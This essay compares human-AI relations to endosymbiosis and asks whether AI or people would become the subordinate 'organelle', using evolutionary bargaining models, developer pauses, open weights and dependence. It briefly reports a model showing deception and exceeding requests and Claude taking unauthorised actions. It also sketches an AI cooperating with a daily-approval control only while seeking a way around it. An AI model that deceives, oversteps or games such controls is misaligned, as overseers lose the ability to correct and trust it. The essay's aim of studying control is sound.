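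Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only 25 per cent of them to be as well off as before, and can keep working with 10 per cent. The limit on θ, the share of its maximum output that an AI would produce alone, is then 0.75. If an AI with θ at 0.5 gave people 30 per cent of the resources, it would produce 70 per cent of its maximum instead of 50, so both sides would gain. An AI with θ at 0.9 would produce 90 per cent alone, so it would give people less than 10 per cent of the resources, which is below the 25 per cent they need to be as well off as before.

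If θ stays below the limit, a good bargain is possible but not guaranteed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and a powerful AI could make that outcome worse for people than never having had AI. In Mohseni's illustrative path of rising capability, exchange stops benefiting people before θ reaches the limit.

People could also gain leverage by threatening to do damage. If an independent AI can produce 100 units of output and people could destroy 30, they could threaten 30 per cent of its output, which is more than the 25 per cent of resources they need. Once the AI can produce 1,000 units, the same threat covers only 3 per cent. Without either kind of leverage, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them.

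Mohseni assumes that human leverage will fade as AI becomes more capable, but accepts that AI may continue to depend on people if new tasks for them keep appearing. Optimists want to keep θ low, which the model doesn't rule out, but they would have to maintain those constraints against an AI that gains more from escaping them as it improves. Mohseni also cites mitochondria as an example of a lasting relationship between very unequal partners, in which the host took control.

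Lo and Zhao ask instead whether competition among AI systems would favour the ones that help people. Needing people isn't enough, because if every AI system benefits when people prosper, a system that contributes nothing benefits just as much. Systems that help must get a reward that the others don't, and Lo and Zhao suggest that people could provide one by repairing helpful systems first after a failure.

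Suppose all the copies of one AI model fail together in one generation out of ten. In normal generations, a helpful copy leaves 1.5 copies and a self-directed one leaves 2, because helping uses resources. After the failure, people restore all the helpful copies but only a tenth of the others. Over the ten generations, a wholly self-directed population grows about 51-fold and a wholly helpful one about 38-fold. A population in which half the copies help in each generation grows about 85-fold, because helping insures the population against the failure. But if 60 per cent of the self-directed copies could recover by themselves, a wholly self-directed population would grow the most, about 307-fold.

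The reward therefore works only if people can tell which systems helped them and the systems can't easily repair themselves. The host in Frean and Abraham's model likewise had to be able to single out the endosymbionts that contributed. Lo and Zhao find that evolution can undermine both conditions, since people may leave it to others to judge the AI systems, and the systems may invest in repairing themselves. Even where some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining.

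One of their results does favour the optimists. In the model, if AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population also weakens AI, so AI can't drive people to extinction. AI's complete dependence on people can protect them even from AI systems that don't help them, as long as that dependence lasts.

### Rainey's argument

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has asked what would turn people and AI into a single unit of evolution. Biologists call such a change a transition in individuality, in which formerly independent organisms become parts of one reproducing individual, as the host and the bacterium did.

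Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that a simple social rule could start such a transition. If a law required everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices, children would inherit both their parents' genes and their parents' AI. Families with more successful combinations of the two would leave more descendants, so natural selection would act on person and device together. Rainey saw little difference in principle between this and the early evolution of the eukaryotic cell. At first only the device would depend fully on the person, but he expected selection to make people dependent on their devices too.

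He cited an experiment on bacteria as evidence that outside rules can create a new unit of selection. Researchers filled 60 wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used two samples from each of the others to start new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours persisted. Selection among communities had overcome selection inside them, but only because the researchers kept enforcing it. The prediction that partners would eventually evolve to stay together without enforcement came from theory.

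Those 35 rounds took 70 days. Thirty-five human generations, at 25 years each, would take 875 years. Rainey expects people and AI to become dependent on each other much faster, because AI devices, unlike hammers, learn from their users and respond at once. But learning within a lifetime could make people dependent on AI without making the pair a unit of evolution.

Rainey also inferred from mitochondria that inheriting the AI from one parent would probably work best, because it avoids conflict between two inherited versions. His main worry was that a government or a religious group could alter what passes from parent to child and so steer people's behaviour.

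In 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the comparison in *PNAS*. The paper's opening paragraphs, reprinted in MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describe an AI embedded across the world that doesn't reproduce but works as one system. It could become the centre that coordinates memory and decisions, while people supply energy and reproduce. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises the result as people becoming subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity. Rainey and Hochberg acknowledged an important difference from the eukaryotic cell. AI comes from within human society, like language or agriculture, whereas the bacterium was already a separate lineage.

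Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, made that difference his subject. "Autogenic" means that a lineage produces the new partner itself. He distinguished three routes:

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Do people and AI reproduce as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI infrastructure changes which people do well | No, though developers keep updating it | No |
| AI systems evolve as separate lineages and become partners | Yes | Possibly, if the partners become closely tied |
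| Children inherit AI systems derived from their parents' | Through human inheritance | Yes |

The worldwide AI of the 2025 paper fits the first route. By Rainey's later account, it would change how people evolve without creating a new individual. It would come closer to creating one if, for example, institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out how to recognise such a transition, not predicting one.

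Rainey warns that people might not control the result. In the eukaryotic cell, the archaeon's lineage gave rise to the nucleus and the bacterium became the subordinate mitochondrion. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in control. People could end up in what Rainey calls "an essential but subordinate role", like the mitochondrion, even though they created AI. Transmissible cancers show that a lineage can become a parasite of the animals it came from. They began as cells of a dog, a Tasmanian devil or a shellfish, and now live independently and spread from animal to animal.

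### Success for the whole, loss for the part

Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of the great transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life, even though the parts lost their autonomy. He and Rainey also want people to steer the process so as to keep their agency.

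The stability of a whole is a poor measure of what happens to its parts, as Rainey's example of businesses shows. Companies compete, but they don't normally reproduce. They might begin to if an AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, because people could copy the system to a new place and staff a similar company around it. Suppose that companies whose staff follow the AI triple in number every decade, while those whose staff often overrule it only double. Starting from equal numbers, the first kind will make up 88 per cent of the total after 50 years. Those companies have succeeded as evolving units, and they may pay their staff well, but almost nobody in them can overrule the AI.

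Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not people can still make their own choices. Rainey recognised this in 2023 when he described another possible transition, in which human groups become like beehives and most people never reproduce. He called it "truly horrific" from the viewpoint of people alive today, although the groups would be well-integrated individuals.

If people and AI became a new unit of evolution, they would not necessarily share a mind, although optimists often describe their partnership that way. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, replies to Rainey and Hochberg that people and AI would share a mind only if they jointly maintained and revised memories of events and used them for many purposes. People can depend on a navigation system without sharing a mind with it. Shi finds that AI already organises information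 for people and that closer routines are emerging, but nobody has established full integration.

### Which party becomes the organelle?

These writers disagree about which party, if either, would end up in the mitochondrion's position. According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. That would make AI the organelle. Rainey thinks people could become the organelle. Optimists about partnership want neither side to govern the other, but mitochondria are a poor precedent for that, because the nucleus has the genes for nearly all mitochondrial proteins. Hendrycks fears that people would have no such role and would become a "displaced, second-class species".

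In the eukaryotic cell, one side took control even though each needed the other. An organelle is also safe only while its host needs it. *Monocercomonoides*, for example, appears to have lost its mitochondria. People in the mitochondrion's position would face the same risk if AI found another source of whatever they supplied.

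## Which conditions of organelle domestication hold for AI systems?

A host cell controls its organelles partly because it regulates when they divide, they rarely leave its line of descent, and they have lost most of the genes they would need to live alone. AI developers have similar control over the copying of models, at least those they keep on their own servers. The other two conditions fit AI much less well, because many models pass freely between unrelated users and AI systems are gaining abilities rather than losing them. Meanwhile, some of the heaviest AI users are handing over work they used to do themselves.

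### Control of reproduction

An AI model is essentially a file of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A model multiplies when someone copies the file to more machines, and it has successors when someone trains a new version. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers decides whether to copy the model and whether to train a successor.

Two leading developers used this power in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

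In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

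Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further and postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January so that it could improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

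In one respect, these companies have more control over AI training than a cell has over the division of its mitochondria. OpenAI could halt part of its training for two weeks and stay in business. A mouse can adjust how often its mitochondria divide, but it dies as an embryo without the protein that splits them in two.

But competition among companies could weaken control over AI, whereas selection among hosts strengthened control over organelles. A host benefits from controlling its organelles' division, because organelles that multiplied at its expense would leave it with fewer offspring. A company that holds back a model bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up about half of a three-month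 lead. Amodei argues that responsible companies also attract job candidates and sometimes customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. But he accepts that there is also commercial pressure in the other direction.

A company's restraint is also hard to check from outside. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Biologists could reduce one of *Angomonas*'s proteins to test whether the host controls its bacterium's division, but outsiders have no equally direct way to find out what a company would have done without its announced pause.

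### Route of transmission

A cell usually has one nucleus, but AI has many developers, and some of them give their models away. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that the developer releases for anyone to download and run. Sharing open weights resembles horizontal transmission, because they pass between unconnected users. Closed models are closer to vertical transmission, since normally only the company that trained them makes copies and successors.

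Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal. A developer can't switch off a model like that. If 10,000 groups download a model and 99 per cent of them delete it after the developer discovers a dangerous fault, a hundred groups still have the weights, and any of them can pass on copies.

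How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open model on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The gap between the two dates is the open model's lag:

| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
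| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December 2026, no open model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Mozilla instead measured the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and got about four months. The true gap may be larger because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Even so, a company can decide who uses its newest model, but it can expect an open model to give others similar measured ability a few months after release.

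In Lynch and colleagues' model, frequent movement between hosts could make it impossible for the host to prevail, because selfish endosymbionts could spread to new hosts. A downloaded AI model, however, doesn't ordinarily move by itself, and people choose which ones to copy. A model that served its users badly would probably lose them, so copying need not favour models that exploit the people who run them.

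Users' choices can favour models that harm other people. If one open model refuses to write fraudulent emails and another agrees, fraudsters will download the second, and their victims have no say. In biological models of endosymbiosis, the host suffers most of the harm its endosymbiont does. With AI, the person who runs a model may benefit while it harms someone else.

People also have good reasons to allow open models. Mozilla mentions a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would deprive a country of useful tools, whereas a host that already has the endosymbionts it needs loses little by keeping new ones out.

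### Custody of essential functions

Like a cell and its mitochondria, people and AI depend on each other's work, but so far work has mostly moved from people to AI.

AI relies on people for almost everything physical. People make its chips, run the power stations that supply them and maintain the data centres. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists several things that could slow AI down, including the pace of chip-making, the growth of power grids and sudden shortages of computing power or electricity. If people stopped doing this work, AI systems would eventually stop too. So in Mohseni's bargaining model, the share of its productivity that AI would keep in the long run without human help must still be close to zero.

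People are handing coding and research to AI. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Other companies are probably seeing the same shift, since Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies.

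Research has followed more slowly. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). "Leads" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share had been under 1 per cent in February, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

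These figures call for some caution. To calculate the 26 per cent, Anthropic had Claude study how its staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then judged how automated the task was. The evaluation group METR independently investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can see that AI's share of the work is rising quickly, but they can't easily verify the rate.

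AI research matters more to the comparison than most kinds of work because it is how AI systems get successors. If AI could design and train the next model by itself, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, it would be like an organelle that had regained the genes for its own division. The AI would still need someone to supply its chips and electricity, just as a bacterium that can divide still needs food.

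### Which side is losing the ability to manage alone?

An engineer who asks Claude for code may still be able to write it by hand, but some evidence suggests that people's ability to work without AI is beginning to weaken. One employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

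Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A smaller share of the company's hiring has also been for junior technical positions. If other employers do the same, fewer people will learn to do the work from the beginning, but the loss would not become serious until today's experienced engineers retire.

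None of these findings shows that people can no longer cope without AI, because counts of code and working hours don't measure dependence. Biologists test dependence by removing the endosymbiont and seeing whether the host survives, as they did in *Angomonas* using antibiotics. A company could run a milder version of that test by switching off its AI agents for a week and recording which systems its staff could still repair.

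People could probably recover more easily than a mitochondrion. Anthropic's engineers were writing nearly all of its code themselves less than two years before these figures, and the textbooks and older programs still exist. A closer parallel is the laboratory amoebae that came to depend on a bacterium for an enzyme they had once made themselves.

AI currently depends on people much more than they depend on it, since it can't keep running without them and they managed without it until recently. But people are becoming more dependent on AI, and progress in robotics and automation could make AI less dependent on people. The current balance is therefore a poor guide to what it will be in ten years.

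### Loss of capability

The comparison fails most clearly on ability, because mitochondria lost nearly all their genes while each new generation of AI can do more. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, 180 times as long as those Opus 3 could complete.

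The gains extend to judgement, which Anthropic describes as the area where people still have an advantage. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and had various Claude models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation had ended, judged the proposals. The best model of November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher in 51 per cent of cases, and the best model of April 2026 did so in 64 per cent. This shows improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than people overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

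Endosymbionts lost genes because mutations destroyed the ones they no longer needed, but a stored model's weights don't decay when nobody uses one of its abilities, and a developer can keep an exact copy. Customers usually pay more for a model that can do more. The nearest thing to an endosymbiont's reduced genome may be a small model built for one purpose, such as the one that diagnoses cassava leaves. The leading developers, however, are competing to build models with many abilities.

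A mitochondrion depends on its host because it lost abilities that it has almost no way to recover, and this kind of dependence tends to deepen with time. AI depends on people because it has not yet acquired certain abilities, such as running a chip factory, so its dependence can end when someone builds a machine that can do the missing work.

### Time and design

The chromatophore of *Paulinella* may have taken 30 million years or more to lose most of the genes it now lacks. If the amoeba divided once a week, that would be more than 1.5 billion generations. This gave natural selection time to act on each small change in the partnership through its effect on the hosts' survival. Lambert's timeline of important open models begins in February 2023 and covers less than four years. Developers test their models, but they have a few months between versions and must decide in advance what to test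 for.

Selection also eliminated failed partnerships. There were many host lineages, so if a bacterium wiped out one, the others carried on. Humanity is a single population, and if everyone relies on similar AI systems, a fatal mistake might leave no survivors to learn from it.

Unlike natural selection, developers can create dependence on purpose. An engineer could design an AI system to stop working each day unless a human-run office approved it, and so produce in weeks a dependence that took an endosymbiont millions of years to evolve. But an AI system that can plan might recognise what the daily approval was for, whereas a bacterium could not foresee that losing a gene would tie it to its host. If the system's goals conflicted with those of the office, it could cooperate for as long as it needed approval while looking for another source of it. A dependence that would hold a bacterium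 might therefore fail to hold an AI system, and developers can't assume that good behaviour under the arrangement would continue without it.

### Prediction and design suggestion

People can use the history of organelles to make predictions about AI or to suggest how to design it, and these uses need different kinds of support. Someone could predict that AI systems will become permanently subordinate because they start out dependent on people. The history supports this prediction only if the conditions that made organelles subordinate also hold for AI. Developers do control the reproduction of closed models, but open models spread horizontally and the abilities of AI are growing. Biology therefore gives the prediction little support, however stable mitochondria have been.

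The opposite prediction, that people will become the subordinate part, has no better support. Rainey warns that this could happen, but we can't estimate how likely it is from the evolution of the eukaryotic cell. People have not lost anything comparable to the genes that bacteria lost as they became organelles, and they can still decide which work to hand over to AI.

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He runs a company that builds AI, so he has an interest in believing that careful companies can make it safe. But his objection also applies to using the history of organelles to estimate the odds for AI. Even if biologists knew what fraction of captured bacteria became organelles, that fraction would come from an undirected process, whereas people can change how AI develops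 as they go.

A design suggestion only has to identify a mechanism that worked in cells and give a reason why people might build something similar. Engineers can then test it on AI systems. Such a suggestion can be useful even though the overall comparison is weak, just as aircraft designers could learn from the shape of a bird's wing even though birds and aircraft differ in many other ways.

*Angomonas* gained control over its bacterium's division without first taking over many of the bacterium's genes. This suggests that people should secure control over the copying of an AI system before they come to rely on it. Open models are copied before that control is in place. A developer following the cell's example would withhold the weights of its most capable models until it had good evidence about how they behave, but this would deny others the benefits that Mozilla describes.

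Endosymbionts could not take back control of a process once the host had the only working gene for it. By analogy, people would keep more control over AI systems by keeping a few essential functions entirely to themselves than by doing a little of everything. Approving new training runs might be one of those functions. Requiring human help with a task that AI could soon do alone would be less useful, because it would add a burden without making the AI depend on people.

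A third precaution, suggested by the amoebae that lost an ability, is to protect people's skills. Companies could keep training junior engineers even when agents are cheaper, and regularly practise running important systems without AI. Hosts that can live without their endosymbiont, such as the alga with the nitroplast, have this kind of safeguard.

Amodei proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If it worked, people would stay involved in making each new generation of models, much as the host still makes the proteins that divide its organelles. Losing one of those proteins often harms a cell immediately, but a country that stopped enforcing such a law might gain an advantage over its rivals before it suffered any harm.
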